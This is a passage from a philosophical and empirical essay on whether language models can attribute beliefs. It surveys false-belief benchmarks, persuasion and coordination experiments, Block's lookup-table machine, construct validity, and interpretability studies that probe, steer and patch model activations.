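| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

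GPT-5 almost always answered that the character was unaware, but it mispredicted what the character would do in more than a third of the stories. It did no better at this prediction than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is over a year older. People answered the same questions about 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less between the question about awareness and the question about behavior.

Every character in these stories is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100% in the first column. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 92% on that question, 22% on the second and 49% on the third. It is therefore unclear how much some of the models understood about Mary, even when their first score was high. The scores well below 50% are more informative, because they show that the models were not guessing. They answered as if Mary knew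 about the mould, much as a reader who ignored Sean's beliefs would say that he will look wherever the book is.

When GPT-4o reasoned aloud, it sometimes made this mistake explicitly. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour's main concern would be safety because the toolbox contained a snake, and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

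Reminding the models of their own answers helped a great deal. When the prompt included its answer about Mary's awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting what she would do, and from 25% to 84% on judging whether her action was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but still judged most of the actions wrongly. So these models could often use the belief once reminded of it. But the reminder does part of the task for them, because realising that Mary's knowledge matters is much of what the question tests.

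Predicting behaviour is not always harder for models than reporting beliefs. GPT-3 was more sensitive to Sean's knowledge when the sentence described where he went than when it described what he thought. But Sean's story repeatedly draws attention to who was in the room, whereas Mary's never mentions what she can see.

### Producing a belief instead of reporting one

In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 outperformed people at producing false beliefs. The task reverses a story like Sean's, because the player starts with a target belief and has to find actions that would produce it. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The player could put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her out of the room, and then move it to the cabinet.

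The researchers also turned each goal into a story that ends with the required beliefs, and asked the models questions about it. To pass, a model had to answer every question about a story correctly. This allows answering and acting to be compared on the same 440 false belief items.

| Subject | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
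| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

The four models look about equally good on the questions alone, with Gemini slightly ahead and GPT-5 last. The order reverses when the models have to act. GPT-5's wrong answers about an item also only weakly predicted whether it would fail at the item itself. It failed to produce the beliefs in 27% of the cases where it had got a question wrong, and in 18% of the cases where it had got them all right. This is good evidence for the objection, because a test made up only of questions would have missed the largest difference between the models.

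The characters in this experiment go wherever the player sends them, and the goal specifies exactly what they should believe. Persuasion requires the player to find out more. In the study by Moore and colleagues, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. If it learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it will choose another. The persuader therefore has to decide which facts to disclose based on what the target already knows and wants.

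In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and ignored any appeal except relevant information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled when the researchers told it what the target knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out itself. People did moderately well in both conditions. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, found a similar result for o1-preview on an earlier version of the task. People beat the model by 11%, except when it already had the target's preferences.

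The researchers then replaced the program with people, who first played the target's role and later, in a third experiment, acted on their own opinions. With people as targets, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, significantly so when it had information about the target. This can't be taken as evidence that o3 had worked out what people believed, because it had failed to persuade the program, which responded only to persuaders who understood its beliefs. With people, o3 may have succeeded through rhetoric. Interactive tests can have shortcuts too, and the researchers would have missed this one if they had tested o3 only on people.

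### Coordinating with a partner

Two other studies from 2026 test whether models can work with a partner who knows different things. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses *Schelling points*, options that people converge on without communicating because they expect one another to. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. For example, one might be a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words might be "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

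| What the players know | Word they should choose | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both of them |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon cannot allow for a tailor, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It does not depend on either profession |

The instructions state who knows what, so the players only have to track and use that information. The 1,260 games involved 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two conditions. When one player knew more, most of the others agreed on the expected word in only 20 to 30% of games, though two players choosing at random would both pick that word about 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew.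 Gemini also classified the players' written reasoning, and by its classification, the players in many of the failures had described each other's knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

Nobody has yet given this game to pairs of people. The researchers worked out the right words in advance. "Bicycle" does stand out from a list about sewing and surgery, but two strangers might settle on another word or fail to agree at all. If they did, the models' failures would be weak evidence about belief attribution. Under the parity condition, these results are hard to use until people have played the game.

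*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has models work together in a simulated house, where each can enter only certain rooms, has some private information, and can send a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge. The first figure requires success in all three attempts, while the second is an average over single attempts. The results differ when single attempts are compared on both measures, and they also differ on the standard tasks.

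| Average over the seven models, single attempts | Completed the task | Answered the belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 19% | 19% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 45% |

On the standard tasks, the models showed no average gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them, and the two Gemini models did better at acting. The gap on the hard tasks is real, but its size depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They generated them mostly from examples that frontier models had failed to complete, which partly explains the low completion rates.

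The models' failures are unlikely to reflect a general inability to carry out the tasks, because the researchers accepted a task only after checking that models could complete it when everyone had all the information. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one. The study did not test people.

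### Is acting on a belief part of attributing it?

*Agentic Large Language Models* calls this difference between answering and acting the knowing-doing gap. Whether the gap counts against saying that a model can attribute beliefs depends on what the model fails to do. Belief attribution includes predicting what people will do from what they believe, so predicting that Mary will pay for the chips is part of the ability. Choosing a winning move, planning a conversation and rationing messages may depend on the ability but are not part of it.

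People can also fail to use what they know about others. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes between inferring another person's perspective, storing it and using it. In one laboratory task, adults often make mistakes when they must consider which objects someone else can't see. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025) measures how well people predict an opponent in rock-paper-scissors separately from how well they play. It also notes earlier findings that people exploit simple patterns but often struggle with complex ones. In the experiment with Olivia's laptop, people who had already passed two practice tasks failed almost half of the false belief goals. We don't conclude that these people can't attribute beliefs, so under the parity condition we can't conclude that about a model from a similar failure.

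But a failure to use a belief can weaken the evidence from correct answers. If a model represents Mary as unaware, that should affect both its answer about what she knows and its prediction of what she will do. If only the answer about what she knows changes, the model may have learned a separate response to questions about awareness, without anything like Whiten's intervening variable connecting it to the model's predictions. We have plenty of other evidence that this connection exists in people, so we would attribute a person's lapse to inattention, but whether it exists in a model is part of what researchers are trying to establish.

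The evidence on GPT-5 is mixed. It mispredicted Mary and others like her in over a third of the stories, yet it produced false beliefs more reliably than people did. One difference is that the second task specified whose beliefs mattered and what they should be. Similarly, older models improved after a reminder, and o3 succeeded when it had a description of its target. These models seem better at working with beliefs than at noticing, without a hint, that beliefs are relevant. That is a substantial weakness, but it is different from being unable to represent what someone believes.

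### What a wide range should contain

The objection succeeds against any claim that story-based tests alone satisfy premise 2. A range wide enough for the argument should include at least these kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | What it adds | Human comparison so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with matched true and false beliefs | Whether answers follow the character's belief | Many |
| Predicting behaviour when the story never mentions what anyone sees or thinks | Whether the model considers beliefs without a hint | 50 stories |
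| Producing a belief by controlling what others see | Whether the model can reason from a belief back to its causes | 40 people, with a different interface |
| Finding out what a partner knows and wants, then using it | Whether the model notices what it still has to learn | Yes, with o3 and o1-preview |
| Coordinating with a partner who has different information | Whether the model keeps its own knowledge apart from the partner's | None in the two studies above |

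Each of the last four also needs a version in which the player is told everything relevant about the other agent. If a model fails that version too, it probably has trouble with planning or with the rules of the game. If it fails only when it has to work out the other agent's beliefs, the failure is much better evidence about belief attribution.

The same model should take all of these tests, and so should people. At present, GPT-5 is best at producing beliefs, o1-preview at predicting what Mary will do, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at choosing the same word as its partner. Premise 2 requires one model to succeed across the range of tests, so separate successes by three models do not satisfy it.

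## The same behaviour from a different process

Even if one model matched people on all of these tests, and kept succeeding when researchers changed the stories, a critic could object that it reached the same answers by different means, and that the means determine whether it attributes beliefs. Higher scores wouldn't answer this objection, because the critic already accepts the scores.

### Block's machine

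The best-known version comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block, a philosopher, was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity and, he thinks, no intelligence. It works as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
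2. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

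The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but we can't tell from his moves how well he understands chess.

If someone typed in Sean's story and asked where he would look for his book, the machine would answer "in the box". A programmer worked out what Sean believed, perhaps years earlier, and the machine only looked up the answer. It doesn't meet even Penn and Povinelli's minimal definition of a mindreader, because it selects a different set of stored conversations for every story and has no internal variable that tracks, across stories, where a character thinks an object is.

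Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, however, Block would count what it worked out as its own, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents did a lot to produce it. Nobody wrote a language model's answers in advance, but people did write the text it learned from. When it repeats a passage from that text, it is like Jones copying a move. If it has learned what being asleep, being absent and being lied to have in common, and applies this to a story unlike any it has read, Block's reasoning suggests that the answer is its own.

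Millière and Buckner recommend starting from the hypothesis that a language model is like Block's machine and looking for evidence against it. They take this hypothesis seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random, where there is no pattern to learn. But they conclude that language models do more than retrieve, because the models can also combine patterns from their training text into something new.

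### A robot that passes the mirror test

Hu and colleagues give a simpler example. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal reaches for its own forehead instead of the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Hu and colleagues point out that the robot's passing doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test has never measured self-recognition in people, because how the robot passes has no bearing on how people pass.

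The engineer offers the same choice that Kosinski offered about false belief tasks. But the robot is a weaker objection than Block's machine to the argument from varied experiments. The robot would also follow its rule and touch its forehead when it saw a red dot on a wall, and it would ignore a green dot on its own forehead. A few different tests would reveal this, which is why premise 2 requires variety. Block's machine would pass any test that fitted into an hour's typing, no matter how varied the questions were.

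Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims researchers might be making when they say a model has a theory of mind. Each later claim includes the one before it.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | The model gives the answers that people give |
| Same computation | It also gets from what happened to what someone believes in the way people do |
| A computation structured like a theory | That shared way of working includes a model of how mental states lead to actions, which can be run backwards to infer the mental states behind an action |

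Block's machine satisfies only the first claim. Hu and colleagues want researchers to test the second. They expect limited progress from inventories of tasks, such as the one Jones and colleagues assembled, because theory of mind affects too many kinds of behaviour to list. They prefer tests designed around a proposed computation, and recommend one called AGENT. In this test, a system can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going around a pit, and then has to apply the same principle to a character who can go through a hole in a barrier.

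This is a good way to choose tests, but the evidence is still behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, which Halina's argument also relies on. Hu and colleagues accept that any evaluation has to measure behaviour in some sense. They disagree with defenders of the argument from varied experiments mainly about how to select the experiments and whether success in them would be enough.

### A test that works for people and not for models

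Ullman expected that later models might pass all his altered stories, but argued that this would not force anyone to accept Kosinski's choice. We could keep using the tests with children and still doubt that a model that passed them had a theory of mind. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and on this view it differs between children and models (*differential construct validity*).

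Ullman's reason is that we never judge what is going on in someone's mind from one set of answers alone. If a detector by a door plays a recording of "have a nice day", we can ignore it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words and meant them. Similarly, when we interpret children's answers, we can take into account that they have received far less input than a language model and that we have reason to think they are structured differently from one.

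Trott and colleagues misleadingly say that Ullman's position is roughly differential construct validity, which they introduce as the view that models can be ruled incapable of attributing beliefs *a priori*, without any evidence. Ullman believes that any human mental ability could in principle be reproduced in silicon, and he suggests combining language models with existing computational models of how people reason about minds. Evidence about how a model works could therefore change his verdict.

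Millière and Buckner give three reasons for thinking that humans have a theory of mind. These reasons support Ullman's view, because each makes a rival explanation of a child's success less likely.

| Reason | Rival explanation that it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| The ability emerges early | The child has learned the answers from a great many similar stories |
| It is specific to agents | The child is good at following stories of any kind |
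| It can vary independently of general intelligence | The child is simply clever |

All three rival explanations are plausible for a language model. It has been trained on a great many similar stories, it is good at following most kinds of text, and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. So the same score is better evidence about a child than about a model, and Millière and Buckner think that ascribing the ability to a model might require its own supporting evidence.

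The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because independent evidence that people have an ability doesn't show that a particular test measures it well. Three-year-olds also struggle with similar tasks that involve no beliefs, and false belief scores are linked to language skills. These findings suggest that even in children, the test is less specific to reasoning about agents than the ability may be.

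Differential construct validity implies that passing the test multiplies the odds of having the ability by a different amount for a child than for a model. A critic who only thinks a model is less likely to have the ability before the test can accept that the multiplier is the same for both.

| Who passes | Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | Effect of a pass on the odds |
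|---|---|---|---|
| A four-year-old | 0.9 | 0.1 | multiplied by 9 |
| A model, on a familiar kind of story | 0.9 | 0.75 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| A model, on a kind of story unlike any it has read | 0.9 | 0.2 | multiplied by 4.5 |

The third row affects how strong a version of the view we should accept. A test may be nearly useless for a model that has read hundreds of similar ones, but that is no reason to dismiss a test the model could not have prepared for. Someone who thinks that *no* behavioural test could be valid for models has to explain why a model without the ability would still be likely to pass the unfamiliar one.

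### Which premise the objection denies

A critic who holds this view can accept the first three premises, about the model's behaviour, the variety of the experiments and how we would judge people. The critic rejects premise 4 as the argument uses it, because the argument assumes that the same answers are similar evidence whoever gives them. Hardly anyone would deny the general principle that similar evidence should be treated similarly.

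If the critic is right, behaviour that would justify ascribing the ability to a person might not justify ascribing it to a model without evidence about how the model produced the behaviour. The argument doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, and the model's success on false belief tasks may still be some evidence that it attributes beliefs. Psychologists can also still use these tasks with children.

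Block's machine does not establish even this. It shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but the argument from varied experiments requires only that behaviour can justify ascribing an ability. If a woman at a chess club wins twenty games in a row, we are justified in thinking she plays well, although she could conceivably be getting her moves from someone else. To reject premise 4, a critic has to show that a process of the wrong kind is a likely explanation of a real model's answers, not just a possible one.

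### What a model could have stored or picked up

A real model very probably could not answer varied questions as Block's machine does. Block considers a rough estimate that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, but it does not help a critic who wants to know what an actual model is doing.

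Storage becomes impossible long before that. Suppose a researcher writes a template for a false belief story with ten slots for names, objects, places, reasons for leaving and so on, with 100 ways to fill each. The template has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, versions. Millière and Buckner report that Google's PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each token had been a complete story with its answer, the training text would have covered only about one version in 28 million. So a model that answers a random sample of the versions correctly is not looking up stored answers.

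A model could easily memorise a fixed set of 192 passages, like the one Trott and colleagues wrote. The passages were new when GPT-3 was tested on them, but the researchers have since made their materials public, so a later model could have learned them. Checks for this are imperfect because, as Millière and Buckner note, methods that look for matching text can miss a paraphrased test item.

But a model that doesn't attribute beliefs need not store every answer. Most of the ten slots make no difference to where the character will look. If only two of them matter, there are 10,000 relevant combinations to learn, and a rule about whether the character watched the move would cover many of them at once. Ullman raises a similar worry, that models might learn "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples" and answer a new story by its similarity to ones they have learned. Such a model would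 handle any number of new names and objects, but it would be unreliable when a character formed a belief in a way unlike anything in its training text.

Block also describes a simpler machine that might do as well as most people in conversation, since people get bored, misread sentences and wander off the subject. It would combine a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks from a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. That program responded to key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might output a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It is much more plausible that a language model relies on a mixture of remembered stories and simple tricks than on complete storage, which is a good reason to compare the errors of models and people as well as their scores.

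If complete storage is impossible and tricks eventually fail, we can infer a lot about a process from the behaviour it produces. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) argues this way against Searle. It replaces his Chinese room with one that requires a much simpler conversation, and argues that even there nothing could produce the behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with Block that the process matters. Block observes that anyone who says intelligence requires sensible answers *without* an exponentially growing search has put a condition on the process, and so has accepted psychologism.

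Another argument for treating models differently is that they may exploit artefacts, which are accidental regularities in a set of test items. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the correct option might usually share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. A model trained on thousands of items from the test could learn this, while a person who takes the test once probably would not. Jones and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to a model that has had no training on the items. They gave GPT-3 their six tasks without any such training, and they found no sign that its training data had contained the previously published materials. Besides, people can benefit from some artefacts too.

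Jones and colleagues are right about artefacts specific to one set of test items, but a model can also learn the usual plot of such stories from ordinary text. Their point is also weaker for newer commercial models than for GPT-3, because outsiders can't check whether developers trained the newer models on similar tests.

### How alike the processes have to be

Showing that a model's process differs from ours would not show that the model lacks the ability. Block himself imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like humans, and that psychologists then discover their minds work differently. Perhaps humans reason directly in the sentences of their own language, while Martians first translate everything into a more logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians are not intelligent. His psychologism rules out at least one kind of process, the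 kind his machine uses, but it does not require every intelligent being to use the same process as humans.

Block's earlier essay *Troubles with Functionalism* describes two mistakes that a theory of mind can make. *Liberalism* is ascribing mental states to things that don't have them, and *chauvinism* is denying them to things that do. A theory that identifies pain with a brain state is chauvinist if some creatures without brains feel pain. Block's main target is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. In a very crude version, pain is the state that skin damage causes and that leads to worry and a cry of "ouch", while worry causes a wrinkled brow. An engineer could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way, and it would feel nothing. Adding detail to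 the theory excludes the machine but may also exclude creatures whose minds work differently from ours. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both mistakes.

The same difficulty arises for belief attribution when researchers decide how finely to compare two processes, which philosophers call the question of grain.

| What has to match | Risk of liberalism | Risk of chauvinism |
|---|---|---|
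| Answers | Includes Block's machine | Low |
| An internal state that follows what a character believes and guides the answers | Includes systems that do not understand that beliefs can be false | Low |
| The steps by which people work out what someone believes | Lower | Excludes Martians, and perhaps some people |
| The activity of the brain | Lowest | Excludes everything without a brain |

The third row is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about what the steps are. Hu and colleagues describe three proposals. People might use something like a theory of how mental states cause actions, they might imagine making the decision themselves, or they might link what they observe directly to mental states. If the second proposal is right, requiring a computation structured like a theory would imply that people don't have the ability either. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is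 unclear what it would mean for a model's computation to be the same as a person's when the model's consists of activity spread across a network and psychologists describe the person's in terms of symbols.

The second row, which is close to Penn and Povinelli's minimal definition, seems the best standard for the basic ability. It excludes Block's machine and admits the Martians, and researchers can apply it without first settling how people attribute beliefs. Those who hold the more demanding definition would also require the system to represent beliefs *as* beliefs, but that requirement concerns what the system represents, and a Martian could meet it too.

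Block would probably find even this standard too liberal. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body, and he thinks it would not be intelligent. Yet if something in your brain keeps track of what Sean believes, the calculation would include a counterpart of it that affects the answer. By the second row's standard, the computer would therefore attribute a belief to Sean. Block offers his verdict as an opinion that needs more discussion, so this example is a much weaker basis for an objection than the machine that looks up its replies.

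### Simpler processes in people

A critic who contrasts a model's shallow process with belief attribution in people also assumes that people do attribute beliefs when they appear to. Heyes's idea of submentalising applies to adults as well as chimpanzees. In *Submentalizing*, Heyes (2014) argues that general processes such as distraction could have produced all of the strongest evidence that adults automatically represent what others see, intend and believe. She suggests that these processes could often substitute for thinking about mental states in everyday life because they are fast and efficient.

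Later experiments have not settled whether she is right. Many use the dot-counting task in which a pictured figure slowed people down. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* (2016) tested her view using figures and arrows with telescopes that either showed or hid a dot, and raised the possibility that general processes explain the whole effect. *Beyond avatars and arrows* (2021) used an unfamiliar object with a recognisable front and varied whether people regarded it as alive. After the researchers removed other flaws in the design, neither the direction the object faced nor its seeming alive was enough to produce the effect, so the results supported neither side.

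This dispute is about *implicit* mentalising, which is fast and unconscious. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* (2024) contrasts it with *explicit* mentalising, which is slow, deliberate and flexible, as when a poker player works out what an opponent intends. Someone who reads about Sean and then answers a question about him has time to reason explicitly, so Heyes's argument gives little reason to think people pass written false belief tests by submentalising.

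People can have an ability without using it every time it would help. Most adults answer 7 × 8 from memory, and we don't conclude that they can't multiply. Similarly, a model that used a shortcut on some stories might still work out what a character believes in others. To find out, researchers would need to test it on stories where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Trott and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether people and models use the same process. If they do, researchers will have to decide whether to call it belief attribution in both or submentalising in both. If the processes differ, Trott and colleagues think researchers could keep using the false belief task to test people while denying that models reason about beliefs in a similar way. That would be consistent, but a difference alone would not show that models lack the ability, since the processes in Block's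 Martians differ from ours too. A critic would also have to show that nothing inside the model both tracks what Sean believes and affects the model's prediction of what he will do.

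## Evidence from inside the model and from its consistency

A critic who suspects that a model reaches its answers by the wrong process can look inside it if its developers have released its parameters. To support the claim that the model can attribute beliefs, researchers would need to find an internal state (an intervening variable, in Whiten's terms) that meets four conditions.

| Condition | In Sean's case | What it rules out |
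|---|---|---|
| The state varies with what the character believes | It differs between believing "box" and believing "basket", wherever the book is | A record of where the book is |
| It does not depend on the wording | It is the same whether Sean was asleep or in the kitchen | A reaction to a phrase such as "does not see" |
| Different kinds of story share it | It also appears when someone lies to him or he reads a wrong label | A separate rule for each kind of story |
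| Altering it alters the answers | If a researcher switches it from "box" to "basket", the model predicts that he will look in the basket | Information that is present but unused |

### Reading a belief out of a network

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has a long list of numbers attached to it, called its *activations*, and components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find out whether activations contain information about a character's belief, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that calculates

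p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the activations, and p is the estimated probability that a statement is true according to the character. The function σ keeps p between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit w and b to labelled examples.

Mohsen Jamali and colleagues made an early attempt at decoding beliefs from language models in 2023. They had previously found single neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that encode information about others' beliefs. In the language models, they found units whose activity differed between true belief and false belief stories.

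In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The last sentence says either that Noor sees the swap or that she does not. The researchers then added a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk. They trained some probes to judge whether the statement was really true and others whether it was true according to Noor.

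Many heads carried accurate information about reality. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. No single cue in the wording could explain this, because whether the statement matches Noor's belief depends both on which milk it mentions and on whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts the answer. A probe this simple cannot combine the two, so the model must already have done so. The model could still have used the rule about who watched the change, since that rule and Noor's belief always give the same answer in these stories.

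Reading information out of a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Someone with a microphone could estimate a car's speed quite well from the noise of its engine, but muffling the engine would not slow the car. Similarly, a model's activations may well carry information about how long Sean's name is, even though that doesn't affect where he will look. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

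### Steering and damaging a model

Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the activations of the most informative heads in chosen directions while the models answered questions about what characters believed. In the table, "both" is the share of scenarios in which a model answered both the true belief and the false belief versions correctly.

| Model and direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
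|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, "true for the character but not in reality" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, "true for the character but not in reality" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The third row shows why decoding is not enough. Probes could decode the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the heads in the corresponding direction had almost no effect. The combined direction worked much better on Mistral-7B. On DeepSeek-7B it raised the score for false beliefs, lowered it for true ones, and barely changed the share of cases in which the model got both right. A push that made the model favour the old contents of the pitcher would have had the same effect.

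The combined direction also had some effect on questions about what characters would *do*, raising the share of cases in which Mistral-7B got both answers right from 26% to 33%. Altering the representation changed the answers, which is the evidence that the represented beliefs matter causally. *Agentic Large Language Models* instead infers this because the findings extended to tasks on which the researchers had not trained the probe, but that alone would show only that the tasks share a representation.

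In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the parameters that most affected models' performance on stories like Kosinski's. They excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text and set the rest of that group to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters substantially lowered scores. Llama-3-8B's average on Kosinski's tasks fell from 62% to 49%, while changing random parameters had no such effect.

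The effect of damaging these parameters does not show that they contain the model's theory of mind, because an ability can depend on parts that do not perform it. The same damage made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and made most of them worse at general knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the method that most of these models use to keep track of word positions. Jamba, which does not use that method, did slightly better after the change.

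The scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are also hard to reconcile with the loss of a specific ability. After the damage, its score on mislabelled containers rose from 88% to 96%, while its score on control stories with an open container fell from 41% to 17%. Stevens Institute of Technology quotes one of the researchers, who works there, as saying that models use patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words "to form internal 'beliefs'". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that answers about beliefs, like many other answers, depend on these patterns.

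### How a model connects people with what they know

Steering can show that something in the activations matters without showing what it represents. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a step-by-step account and tested each step. In their stories, Bob might fill an opaque bottle with beer, after which Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it. Suppose the question is what Carla believes is in the cup. According to their account, Llama-3-70B proceeds as follows:

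1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together with "beer", and the marks for Carla and the cup together with "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it retrieves their marks and finds the drink stored with the same marks. At this point it has only "the second drink".
4. It uses "the second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

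The researchers call each retrieval a *lookback*. To test the account, they ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. For the other story, they reversed the order and changed the drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink.

The researchers copied the activations at the last position before the answer from another story into the model's run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations must already have contained the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Their account predicts this because the activations at those layers contain only "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.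 Simply damaging the model or copying over a finished answer would probably not produce this result.

In other stories, an extra sentence specified whether Bob could observe Carla's actions. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations for that sentence from a story in which he could observe her into one in which he couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model therefore has an internal state that depends on who can see whom, and that state affects which beliefs it attributes. The researchers found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

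This is strong evidence about how the models answered these questions, but the questions were undemanding. The prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the models did not have to work this out. The stories also involve no false beliefs, since Bob either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The same lookup would presumably work for a question that isn't about beliefs, such as what Carla put in the cup.

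The researchers found preliminary evidence of the same steps in the set of stories where characters can be mistaken, which includes the one about Noor's milk. But different parts of the activations carried the information in the two sets. The model seems to use a similar method for both but not the same internal state, so the third condition is at best partly met. A later study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), likewise attributes the separation of belief from reality to how a model routes information.

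### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for a state common to much more varied problems, comparing beliefs with photographs and short Python programs.

| Problem | Outdated version | Up-to-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Alice go to find the food truck? | She sees it on Elm Avenue and drives off before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane | She sees the owner move it, then drives off |
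| Where does the photograph show the truck? | The photographer takes it before the move | The photographer takes it after the move |
| What does list b contain? | The program makes b a copy of list a, then changes a | The program makes b another name for list a, then changes a, so b changes too |

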